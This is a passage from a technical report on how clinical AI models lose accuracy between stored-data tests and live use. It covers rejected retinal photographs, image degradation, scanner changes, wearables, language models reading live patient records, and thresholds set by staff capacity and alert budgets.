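Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and some believed that the rejected ones showed healthy eyes. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede writes that the team changed the rules during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

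Beede and colleagues found that the laboratory figure applied to only part of the clinics' work. Their findings are not evidence that the model graded the accepted photographs badly, because they did not set out to measure its accuracy, which a parallel study covered. News reports nonetheless described the model as having failed in real life.

### Counting the rejected photographs

The laboratory test had poor photographs too. The regional grader, the model or both judged 4,595 of the 29,943 (15.3%) ungradable, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues excluded them. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. Excluding these photographs can do so because it removes patients from the calculation, some of whom have the disease, and leaves the clearer photographs, which are easier to grade.

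The size of the first effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that 10,000 photographs include the same share of ungradable ones and that 12.2% of all 10,000 show referable disease, the rate among the gradable photographs in the Thai study.

- The 8,465 gradable photographs include 1,033 with disease. The model finds 1,000 of these and raises 327 false alarms.
- The 1,535 ungradable photographs include another 187 with disease.

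If nobody follows up the ungradable photographs, the software finds 1,000 of 1,220 cases, a sensitivity of 0.82. If the clinic refers every patient with an ungradable photograph, it misses few cases, but those patients make up more than half of its referrals.

| Treatment of ungradable photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
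| Counted as "no disease found" | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Counted as referrals | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The sensitivity of 0.82 could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the 4,595 photographs include some that only the human grader rejected, and the model itself rejected fewer. It could be too high because people with ungradable photographs may be sicker. Cataracts, which are more common in older people and people with diabetes, cloud the photograph, and so can bleeding into the eye from advanced retinopathy. If disease were twice as common among the ungradable photographs as among the gradable ones, the sensitivity would be 0.71.

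The sensitivity of 0.968 may also be too high for the gradable photographs. Specialists reviewed mainly the photographs on which the model and the regional grader disagreed, and the study assumed that the shared grade was correct for the rest. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had specialists check a 5% sample of the agreed cases and extrapolated from it, the estimated sensitivity fell to 0.862. Counting ungradable photographs as misses would reduce that to 0.73.

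The right row of the table depends on the clinic's rule for handling rejected photographs, so a test report should state the rejection rate and give results under that rule, but many don't. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review of retinal screening in poorer countries in which about 31 studies had excluded ungradable images. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same inconsistency in studies of age-related macular degeneration, another eye disease.

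### Later screening studies

The parallel accuracy study in Thailand supports Google's model on the photographs it could grade. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For vision-threatening retinopathy, the model had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Specialists who read the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and about the same specificity. These figures are not directly comparable with the laboratory's 0.968, which also covered milder disease.

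Rejections remained common. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that 8% to 39% of images in the Thai study were rejected. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients for retinopathy, swelling at the center of the retina (macular edema), poor eyesight or ungradable photographs.

Google's model had a similar problem in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) tested it on one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The model classed 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for expert graders, so the experts could read at least 350 photographs that the model could not. Clinics have still adopted the model, and Google reports that it has supported more than 600,000 screenings.

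Software with a low rejection rate may be accepting ungradable images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a different product at a community health center in India. The software rejected only four of 686 eyes, although human graders considered 50 ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. Its sensitivity was 78.9% for referable retinopathy and 26.5% for macular edema, though only 34 eyes had edema. Poor photographs may or may not explain the misses, but someone needs to check a sample of the images the software accepts as well as those it rejects. One prospective study, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), had two specialists score the quality of every image from 1 to 3 and counted an image as ungradable if they disagreed about it.

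Nearly all photographs can be graded under controlled conditions. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) used a single camera and identical lighting for every patient, and 1,992 of its 1,996 photographs were gradable. A clinic with older cameras should expect a much lower share.

Commercial products differ widely in accuracy even on identical images. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of eight systems on about 200,000 visits to a London screening program, where staff widen patients' pupils with drops and take two photographs of each eye. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people without retinopathy. In an earlier comparison of seven systems on retinal photographs of American veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

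### Compression and file conversion

Lossy compression shrinks a file by permanently discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate* (2026) points out that past research mostly tested whether doctors could still read the result. A model, however, may rely on detail that doctors ignore.

Recent experiments on moderate compression are fairly reassuring. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* (2026) tested a fracture-detection model on degraded X-rays of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. The model kept an accuracy of 90% when JPEG compression cut the file size by 70%, and its accuracy was still above 81% when the cut was 90%. *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* (2026) did a similar test on microscope slides of lung cancer, using the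 Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 means a perfect match. The score changed by less than 2% at compression rates up to 10, which normally means a file a tenth of the original size. But this was a pilot study at one institution, and the result may not apply to other tissues or scanners.

In the wrist study, blur reduced accuracy more than compression did, and by 5% to 12% more than other kinds of degradation that changed the pixel values by a similar amount. A general image quality score is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose, and the team has to run the model on degraded images to measure the loss.

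Converting images between file formats can also change them in ways an AI model detects. In *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance* (2025), researchers converted slides from a scanner maker's format to DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The conversion compressed the slides a second time. People saw no difference at the magnifications used for diagnosis, but an AI model could tell the two versions apart, possibly because the converted ones were less sharp. This suggests a risk in pooled datasets. If most cancer slides came from a hospital that converts its files and most healthy ones from a hospital that doesn't, a model could learn to recognize the conversion. The experiment doesn't prove that a diagnostic model would lose accuracy.

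These studies start with good images and degrade them in one way at a time, which isolates the cause but doesn't test combinations. A clinic may photograph a patient in poor light with an old camera and then compress the image, and the combined drop in performance may not equal the sum of the separate drops.

### A new scanner or new scanner software

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners increasingly use neural networks to build a clean image from a faster, noisier scan. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (2025) describes two studies that passed such images to AI models for detecting prostate cancer. The images were as good as conventional ones or better, by both measurement and human opinion, but the models did worse on them. *Prostate MRI quality improvement* (2026), from a European working group of radiologists, adds that diagnostic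 models often depend on image quality more than human readers do, because an experienced reader can allow for flaws.

An update that a hospital's radiologists welcome could therefore make a model less accurate. If the scanner keeps its raw data, a team can reconstruct each image with both the old and new methods and compare the model's outputs before the switch.

Properly checking a model on images from a new scanner requires cases with known diagnoses, which take months to collect. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the model's accuracy from unlabeled images in the meantime. A classifier gives each answer a confidence score. Using older labeled images, the method adjusts these scores separately for each diagnosis until the average confidence matches the actual accuracy. It then applies the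 same adjustment to images from the new scanner and uses the average confidence as the accuracy estimate, so an average of 0.80 gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. Across 6,572 test settings, the method reduced estimation error compared with earlier methods by 43% in real-world classification tasks and by more than half in outlining tasks.

The estimate depends on the model becoming less confident as it becomes less accurate. A model that is confidently wrong on the new scanner's images would pass, so the method is better suited to raising an early warning than to approving the scanner.

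### Extra information that the clinic has to estimate

Some models receive additional information along with the image, such as the scanner settings or a region marked by an expert. A test dataset may contain the correct value, while the clinic has only an estimate. *When Oracle Conditioning Misleads Deployment* (Cao, Pham and Pham, 2026) measured how much this difference can matter in echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart).

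Their models outline structures of the heart in a single frame of video. The models also receive the frame's phase, its position within the heartbeat, from 0 when the main pumping chamber is fullest to 0.4 when it has contracted the most. In the research data, experts had marked those two frames and the team calculated the phase of the others. In use, no frames are marked, so the model has to estimate the phase from the image. It does this in a first pass with the phase set to 0, then uses that estimate to outline the heart in a second pass.

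Cao and colleagues tested each model in three ways, with the same image and the same trained network:

- with the correct phase from the experts' marks;
- with the phase that the model had estimated, as in real use;
- with a random phase, to find out how far the model depends on this input.

One model was built as a stress test. Its training strongly rewarded similar outlines for different patients at the same phase, and the team kept the version that scored best with the correct phase. The table gives Dice scores on patients held out from training, 50 in CAMUS and 1,276 in EchoNet-Dynamic.

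| Dataset | Model | Correct phase | Estimated phase | Random phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMUS | Stress test | 0.906 | 0.264 | 0.038 |
| CAMUS | With safeguards | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.910 |
| EchoNet | Stress test | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.160 |
| EchoNet | With safeguards | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.922 |

A conventional test would report only the correct-phase column, where all four models look equally good. On CAMUS, the stress-test model was useless with the phase it would have in a clinic. On EchoNet, it worked with the estimated phase, but the random-phase test exposed a weakness that could matter if, for example, a new ultrasound machine made the estimates worse. Real phase errors are not random, so 0.160 measures the model's dependence on phase and does not forecast its performance in a clinic.

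The collapse to 0.264 is an extreme case. The team trained the CAMUS stress-test model three times, and only one run collapsed with the estimated phase, though all three did badly with a random phase. The phase estimate did not cause the collapse, because a model trained without the strong reward had about the same average error in its phase estimates (0.194, against 0.195) and lost only 0.004 on the validation patients. Both errors are large on a scale of 0 to 0.4, so the small loss suggests that the model without the strong reward made little use of the phase.

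The safeguards were a weaker training reward, random errors and omissions in the phase during training, and choosing the final version by its score with the estimated phase. These worked, but a model that received no phase scored practically the same, 0.906 on CAMUS. A team that finds a large difference between the first two tests should therefore also check whether the extra input is worth having.

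Good outlines did not guarantee good measurements. Cao and colleagues used the CAMUS outlines to calculate the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the chamber pumps out with each beat. With the estimated phase, the stress-test model gave unusable values for 28% of patients and was wrong by an average of 39 percentage points for the rest. The safeguarded model in the table was wrong by 9.4 points and the model without phase by 8.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 50 patients. Experts had chosen the frames in which the chamber was fullest and most contracted, so errors in a clinic would probably be larger.

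### Wearables and home devices

No technician is there to notice when a wearable makes a bad recording. *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches* (Ahmed and Noury, 2026) reviews devices that aim to measure blood sugar with light instead of a needle. Of the 37 studies that scored highest among 245 on the review's own quality scale, 35 reported no real-time or prospective test. The lower-scoring studies, which were excluded, probably did no better.

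Only one of the other two studies gave a usable comparison. Its R² fell from 0.989 on stored data to 0.984 in use. If blood sugar varied equally in both tests, the typical error grew by about a fifth, which is still a small loss. The study gave few details of the people it tested, so it is unclear how closely they resembled the training group. In another study, of five people, the error rose from 14 mg/dL to between 25 and 69 mg/dL on people absent from the training data. Splitting the data by patient exposes this problem.

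Stored recordings also tend to come from people sitting still. Ahmed and Noury list movement, temperature and a shifted sensor among the disturbances that occur together in daily life. They advise researchers who reuse an old dataset to match its sampling rate on the new device. To capture a vibration, a device must take more than two readings per cycle, so a pulse signal with content up to 14 cycles per second needs more than 28 readings per second. If a watch takes only 25 to save its battery, a 14-cycle component shows up as a false 11-cycle one unless a filter removes it first. A model trained on faster recordings won't have been trained on that false pattern. To test for this, a team can reduce the stored recordings to 25 readings per second, using the watch's own filter, and rerun the model.

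Gaps in a recording affect accuracy in the same way as rejected photographs. Suppose a monitor is meant to warn of low blood sugar, and its wearers have 20 episodes. The sensor loses contact during five of them, and the monitor catches 13 of the other 15. A study that keeps only complete recordings reports a sensitivity of 0.87, but the wearers were warned in only 13 of 20 episodes, or 0.65. Gaps are also unlikely to be random, since exercise both shakes the sensor and lowers blood sugar. A better test records the gaps that occur when volunteers wear the device in ordinary life, then cuts similar gaps into the complete recordings during similar activities.

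The way software fills a gap can introduce leakage. If data are missing from 14:00 to 14:20, a programmer with the stored recording may draw a straight line between the readings on either side, but a live device at 14:10 doesn't have the 14:20 reading. The test has to fill gaps using only earlier readings, such as by repeating the last value.

Finally, the model on the device may differ from the one the team tested. A watch has little memory and power, so engineers often shrink a model, for example by storing each of its internal numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. This takes a quarter of the space but rounds every number to one of 256 levels. Most outputs hardly change, but a score of 0.503 may become 0.497 and fall below an alert threshold of 0.5. Engineers may also rewrite the signal-filtering code, which can introduce other differences. The team can detect these changes by running stored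 signals through the finished program on the device, comparing its outputs with those of the original model, and counting the alerts that appear or disappear.

Running a model locally avoids the slow uploads that troubled the Thai clinics. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) tested offline retinal screening software at an outpatient department in Liberia, but that study, too, measured accuracy only on patients with gradable photographs.

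## Testing language models on records as they arrive

Written notes are also selected before anyone tests a model on them. A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a reply. Researchers have mostly tested such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of 87 tasks drawn from real clinical text, notes that most others use exam-style questions or text from research papers. Models do very well on these. According to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, scored 96% on questions derived from the US medical licensing examination.

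The writer of an exam question describes the patient in a paragraph, choosing the facts that matter and making sure they lead to one answer. At 06:00, the record of the woman recovering from bowel surgery might instead contain a surgeon's finding of a soft abdomen, copied forward from the day before, a night nurse's entry about new pain, and a progress note that a junior doctor opened at 05:40 and hasn't finished. A model on the ward would receive the same paragraph several times, two accounts that disagree, and no plan.

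### Supplying the facts or the whole record

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao et al., 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to find the relevant facts itself. The study turned 1,500 decisions from the records of 976 pregnant patients at one hospital into multiple-choice questions, with answers taken from guidelines or textbooks. Each of 17 models answered every question three times, first with only the facts that the answer depends on, then with all the records from the day of the decision, and finally with the patient's whole history up to that point. An average history contained 479 laboratory results, 82 vital-sign measurements and 25 notes.

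| Model | Facts supplied | Same-day records | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.2% | 60.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 58.7% | 48.6% | 51.1% |

All 17 models did worse with the whole history than with the facts supplied, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points. The patient, question and correct answer stayed the same, so the drop comes from finding and using the facts in a long record. The ranking also changed, with Gemma-4-26B falling from third to sixth. Models trained on medical text had no advantage, and the best general model's lead over the best medical one grew from 4.2 to 7.4 points.

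Three of the medical models did worse with the whole history than with one day's records. Xiang and colleagues connect this to these models' shorter context windows (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once). But two general models with windows of 131,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) did better with the whole history, which averaged only about 31,000 tokens. A record that fits in the window can evidently still be too long for the model to use well.

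Errors also clustered by patient. Among 240 patients with two decisions each, most models were more likely to get the second decision wrong if they had gotten the first wrong. Questions about the same patient are therefore not independent evidence.

The four commercial models in the study were fast, cheap versions, and the team turned off extended reasoning in the open models, so the strongest current models may lose less performance. The team also cut the histories by timestamp, so the test measures the effect of a long record but not of an unfinished one.

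*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, in which models that did well on licensing exams lost up to 15% on patient cases from MIMIC-IV. That comparison changed the questions as well as the input, so it is weaker evidence about what caused the drop.

### The whole case or one step at a time

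A benchmark case is also already complete, which affects the tests and treatments a model orders. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 96 admissions to a cardiology ward in China as 457 decision points, roughly one for each day with new results. At each point, an AI system had to give a working diagnosis, order tests and treatments, and decide where the patient should go next.

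The test had two versions. In the stepwise version, the system received only the results available at the time of each decision, along with its own earlier decisions. In the whole-record version, it received every result from the stay, including later ones, although the prompt stated the time of the decision. A second language model then judged each decision against what was known at the time. The table pools results from five models, and a run is one model taken through one admission.

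| | Stepwise | Whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an acceptable final diagnosis | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Earlier decisions that already named the final diagnosis | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Earlier decisions that were defensible at the time | 69.7% | 41.9% |
| Runs with at least one unacceptable earlier decision | 55.3% | 88.7% |

The orders changed most clearly in the systems built on Google's Gemma model. With the whole record, Gemma-3-27B ordered 0.67 fewer immediate tests and 0.53 more treatments per patient at admission. This makes sense because a system that already has Wednesday's angiogram has little reason to order a blood test for a heart attack on Monday, and it can start treating narrowed arteries before anyone has seen them.

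A test that scores only the diagnosis would miss this and might even reward it. In the second row of the table, the whole-record version looks slightly better. On ASCENT, a public benchmark that releases each case in stages, adding the later findings to the prompt raised the models' average score from 0.480 to 0.528.

Across all the cases in the study, the judging model rated 50.0% of stepwise decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for physicians, so the percentages in the last two rows are rough. A simpler check, using the random identifier assigned to each result, supports the main finding. In 52.8% of the earlier decisions made with the whole record, the system cited the identifier of a result that did not exist yet.

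Physicians also reviewed a sample of the stepwise runs and estimated that 55.2% of those ending in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. The physicians often disagreed about harm, so this figure is uncertain too, but it is a good reason to score the decisions along the way.

The replay still differs from a ward in some ways. Chen and colleagues removed the doctors' assessments and plans so that the systems could not copy them, whereas a live system would receive them in the notes. If a system orders a test that nobody performed, the replay has no result to return. The systems also received their own earlier answers. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) points out that the evidence and the model's previous judgment then change together,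 so it is hard to tell which one caused a new answer. Running each step with and without the earlier answers would separate the two effects.

### Immunotherapy side effects: a fall in live use

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack a tumor. In up to 40% of patients, the immune system also attacks healthy organs, and hospitals record these side effects mainly in free text. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built in Boston to extract them from individual notes. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and covers six side effects, including inflammation of the lungs (pneumonitis) and of the heart. It reports whether the patient has each side effect now or had it before, how severe it is, whether the clinician attributes it to the drug, and how certain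 the clinician is.

The team reports its results as F1 scores. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

The heart disorder screening test described earlier had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a PPV of 0.62, which gives an F1 of 0.70. Like PPV, F1 depends on how common the condition is. If only 40 of the 1,000 people had the disorder, F1 would drop to 0.33 at the same sensitivity and specificity. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, such as each grade of severity, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one.

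Gallifant and colleagues tuned the prompts on 26 notes and tested the system on 263 others. F1 was 0.92 for detecting current side effects, and macro F1 was 0.66 for grading their severity. The system then ran silently from May to July 2025 on 884 new notes, with an overall F1 of 0.76 and a macro F1 of 0.52. It agreed with the human reviewer on severity in 62% of notes and on whether the drug caused the side effect in 87%.

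The team attributes the fall to changes in the notes and patients. The live notes were written years after many of the stored ones, used different templates, and covered a wider range of symptoms and writing styles. These explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them separately. Unfinished notes are probably not a major cause, because the software collected new notes once each morning, by which time most would have been complete.

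The prompts may have fitted the stored notes too closely. The team tuned them only on notes from patients with pneumonitis, and pneumonitis tied for the highest F1 on the stored notes (0.96) but had the lowest in live use (0.71). The labeling of reference answers also changed during live use, from two people for the first 102 notes to one research assistant for the other 782. F1 would also have fallen, even with the same error rates, if side effects were less common in the live notes than in the test set.

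Part of the drop in F1, from 0.92 on stored data to 0.76 on live data, may come from how the scores were calculated. The stored-data figure averages the scores for notes with and without a side effect. Gallifant and colleagues don't state that they averaged the live figure in the same way. If 0.76 covers only notes with a side effect, and the score for notes without one was, say, 0.98, the comparable live figure would be 0.87.

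The macro F1 figures are even harder to compare. The 0.66 covers severity alone and averages the scores for the six side effects, with any grade that had no examples scored as a perfect 1.0. The 0.52 also covers blame and certainty, and it pools all six side effects. The six live scores average 0.61. Live performance was probably worse, but these figures don't show by how much. The team could have avoided the problem by choosing one formula before the silent run and applying it to both sets of notes.

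### COMPOSER-LLM: a match in live use

Two emergency departments at UC San Diego were already using COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis. Every hour, it uses vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data to calculate a patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model for uncertain cases.

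A score above 0.75 triggers an alert directly. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, the language model Mixtral 8x7B checks the notes for each sign on a list, such as low urine output, and answers yes or no. A probability formula uses the answers to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure. The system raises an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the language model found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

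| | Stored data, October–December 2023 | Live data, May–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.0087 | 0.0086 |

The live run was silent, and the language model received notes as they stood, including unfinished ones. Performance still held up. Sepsis was slightly more common in the live period (18.4% of patients, compared with 16.6%), which would by itself have raised the PPV to about 56%, so the higher PPV doesn't mean that the system improved.

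Several features may explain the match, although the study did not test them separately. The live period began only four months after the stored data ended, at the same hospitals. COMPOSER had already run on live data there, so the team knew its data feed. The language model only answered yes-or-no questions about listed signs, and it ran only about ten times a day. A missing paragraph matters less for that task than for grading severity from the full text.

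The language model also can't run until a clinician has started a note or a radiologist has filed a report. It searches this text for signs that a clinician already suspects infection. An unfinished note may therefore be enough to trigger an alert, but the alert may tell the doctor little they don't already know.

Two counting rules affect the absolute figures, though not the match. The study included only patients whose COMPOSER score passed 0.5 at least once. Septic patients whose score never did are missing from the calculation, like the rejected photographs in Thailand, so the true sensitivity is lower. The team also counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if sepsis ranked first, but the system raises an alert whenever sepsis ranks in the top five, so nurses would see more false alarms than the PPV suggests.

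The live period lasted 46 days and included 754 patients, 139 of them with sepsis. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 63% to 78%, so the data can't rule out a real drop of several points. The run took place in late spring, so it did not test how well the system distinguishes sepsis from influenza during a winter flu season.

### What to fix before the test starts

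Small choices in the setup can change the results a great deal. The immunotherapy system normally runs its detection step three times, and another call to the model settles any disagreement. Running it once cut F1 from 0.92 to 0.78 on the stored notes. When Shashikumar and colleagues asked Mixtral directly whether the patient had sepsis, instead of asking about individual signs, sensitivity dropped from 72.1% to 34.4%. Before the test, a team should therefore write down and freeze:

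- the exact version of the model, including any rounding of its internal numbers to save memory;
- the prompt and the required format of the reply;
- the setting that controls randomness, and the number of runs per note;
- the rule that chooses which text the model receives;
- the code that processes the reply, including what it does with a reply it can't process.

*Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* recommends testing on the software and hardware the hospital will use. It compared three models of similar size on the same setup and found large differences in how reliably they produced usable output.

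The team must also find out which version of each note existed at the prediction time, because an edited note causes the same problem as the corrected potassium. If the junior doctor adds "probable leak, start antibiotics" to her 05:40 note at 09:15, and the warehouse copy is still stamped 05:40, the 06:00 prediction will use a diagnosis written more than three hours later. If drafts were not saved, the team can leave out notes that were unsigned at the prediction time, but this also removes the half-written text that a live model would receive.

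The cut-off for notes has to be the same for every patient. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* predicts whether patients will go home the day after spine surgery. For patients who did, the researchers used only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, they used notes up to two days before discharge, which can cover several days. The amount of text, or a phrase such as "postoperative day 3", could therefore reveal the outcome, even though the researchers masked words such as "discharge". A live model predicting on the evening of surgery would have one day of notes for everyone.

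The model may not receive all of the notes, even when they are correct. COMPOSER-LLM splits the notes into passages of 1,000 tokens and, for each sign, sends the model the five that best match the question. If doctors have copied a paragraph forward for five days, the search might return five near-identical passages and miss the new finding. A test on short, clean notes would not reveal this. The team should run the same search on full records and save the passages it selects, so reviewers can tell whether the model misjudged a fact or never received it.

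Freezing a model is harder when another company hosts it. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* covers a chatbot's first 129 days in use. At the first maintenance after the study, the operators replaced the model that searched the chatbot's database and the one that indexed its text, so the published error rates were measured on a system that patients no longer use. The study also notes that providers retire old models, so nobody can exactly reproduce the original answers.

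A hospital can prepare for a model replacement by saving a few hundred inputs exactly as the model received them, along with its replies and the clinicians' verdicts. When the provider announces a replacement, the team runs the old model twice on these inputs to measure how much its answers vary by chance, then runs the new one. Clinicians review the cases where the new model's answers differ. If the new model differs from the old one much more than the old model's two runs differ from each other, the hospital should treat it as a new system and repeat the silent run. The team has to make this comparison while the old model is still available.

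The saved cases also go out of date as templates and treatments change. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a language model to write new questions and answers from real patient notes, which saves clinicians the work of updating the test by hand. Clinicians would still need to check a sample, because the model can get the answers wrong.

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model, as UC San Diego did with Mixtral, can decide for itself when to change it. Running its own copy may mean giving up some accuracy. The open models that Gallifant and colleagues ran on their own computers did worse than GPT-4.1-mini, although open models have improved quickly since then.

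## Measuring accuracy within the limits on staff, time and uptime

A team can build a ward's operating limits into a test on stored data if it knows how common the condition is, how many patients the staff can review in a day, how long data take to reach the model and how often the system is down.

### Few cases, many false alerts

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

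PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If 20% of the test cases have the condition, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If 1% have it, the PPV is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or 7.5%. In a full 500-bed hospital where 1% of patients have the condition, the model would flag four of the five who have it and about 50 of the other 495, so staff would check about 54 patients to find four cases.

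A model with a high AUROC can still flag many patients who don't have the condition. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* describes models that researchers built and tested on more than 1.6 million emergency visits. The AUROC was above 0.92, but at thresholds that caught most cases, staff would have to evaluate 45 to 68 children for each one who went on to develop sepsis.

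A team whose test set contains extra cases can put the ward's prevalence into the formula. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on the ward as in the test set, which may be false if the added cases were unusually severe.

### Setting the threshold by what staff can review

Suppose the staff of the 500-bed hospital can review only 20 patients a day. To reproduce this limit, a programmer goes through the stored data one day at a time, ranks that day's patients by score and keeps the top 20. The sensitivity at capacity is the share of all true cases that appear on those daily lists.

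The table continues the example, assuming that the scores of patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width. The model's AUROC is 0.93 throughout.

| Policy | Patients reviewed per day | Cases found, of 5 | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, everyone reviewed | 54 | 4.0 | 80% | 7.5% |
| Original threshold, 20 reviewed in no particular order | 20 | 1.5 | 30% | 7.5% |
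| Higher threshold, about 20 flagged | 20 | 3.1 | 62% | 15% |
| Threshold that gives a PPV of 28.5% | 7.6 | 2.2 | 43% | 28.5% |

The hospital should expect a sensitivity of 62% only if it raises the threshold. If it keeps the original threshold and nurses work through the list until they run out of time, they find fewer than half as many cases.

A fixed threshold also flags more patients on some days than on others. A threshold that flags an average of 20 patients a day would flag more than 20 on nearly half of all days. For that to happen on only about one day in 20, the average would have to be about 15, which lowers sensitivity to about 56%. A daily list of the top 20 never exceeds the limit, but a list drawn up at 06:00 can't include a patient who deteriorates at noon.

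Staff may also refuse to use a model with a low PPV. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea, whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of alerts should be correct. The last row of the table uses that figure. The paper proposes a measure that compares models only at thresholds where the PPV is high enough and the number of alerts is low enough.

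*From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for monitoring in intensive care, recommends agreeing on an alert budget with the clinical team before training the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, which makes 120 scores a day. If staff will tolerate two alerts a day, the model may flag at most 1.7% of scores.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, simulated limited staffing with records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift and has time to check between 10 and 100 of them. The assistant has a 60% chance of checking a patient after an alert and a 10% chance without one, for example because a colleague asks. Checks made without an alert use the same limited time.

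Fixed thresholds, which flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients regardless of staffing, missed up to 40% of the septic patients that the best threshold would have reached in time. The best threshold sometimes flagged more patients than staff had spare time to check. With time for 20 checks, the checks staff made without an alert would fill the shift, so a rule that only used spare capacity would flag nobody. Flagging the top 5% to 8% was still better, because those patients were more likely to have sepsis than the ones they displaced.

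Staffing also changed which model was better. With time for 10 to 30 checks, a model with an AUROC of 0.806 reached 13% more septic patients on average than Epic's updated sepsis model, which had an AUROC of 0.826. The 10% and 60% are estimates from a clinical collaborator, and nobody has tried these thresholds on a ward, so the percentages illustrate the effect but don't predict its size elsewhere.

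### Counting alerts over time

False alarms per patient-hour is a common measure of how often alerts will interrupt a nurse's shift, which PPV doesn't show. It is the number of false alarms divided by the total hours of monitoring across all patients. If a system monitors 30 patients for 24 hours and raises six false alarms, the rate is 6/720, or 0.0083. COMPOSER-LLM's live rate of 0.0086 means about four false alarms a day for every 20 patients.

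*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) tested alerts for low blood pressure during surgery and found 0.230 false alerts per hour of monitoring, or more than two an hour across ten simultaneous operations. The system caught only 96 of 589 episodes (16.3%). The paper also notes that a threshold chosen to meet an alert budget on one dataset may not meet it on the next, so test results should include the alert rate actually measured.

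If a score refreshes every 30 minutes and stays above the threshold for 12 hours, it can set off about 24 alerts for one patient, so hospitals often silence an alert for several hours after it fires. The accuracy test has to apply the same rule, because silencing can hide useful alerts as well as repeats.

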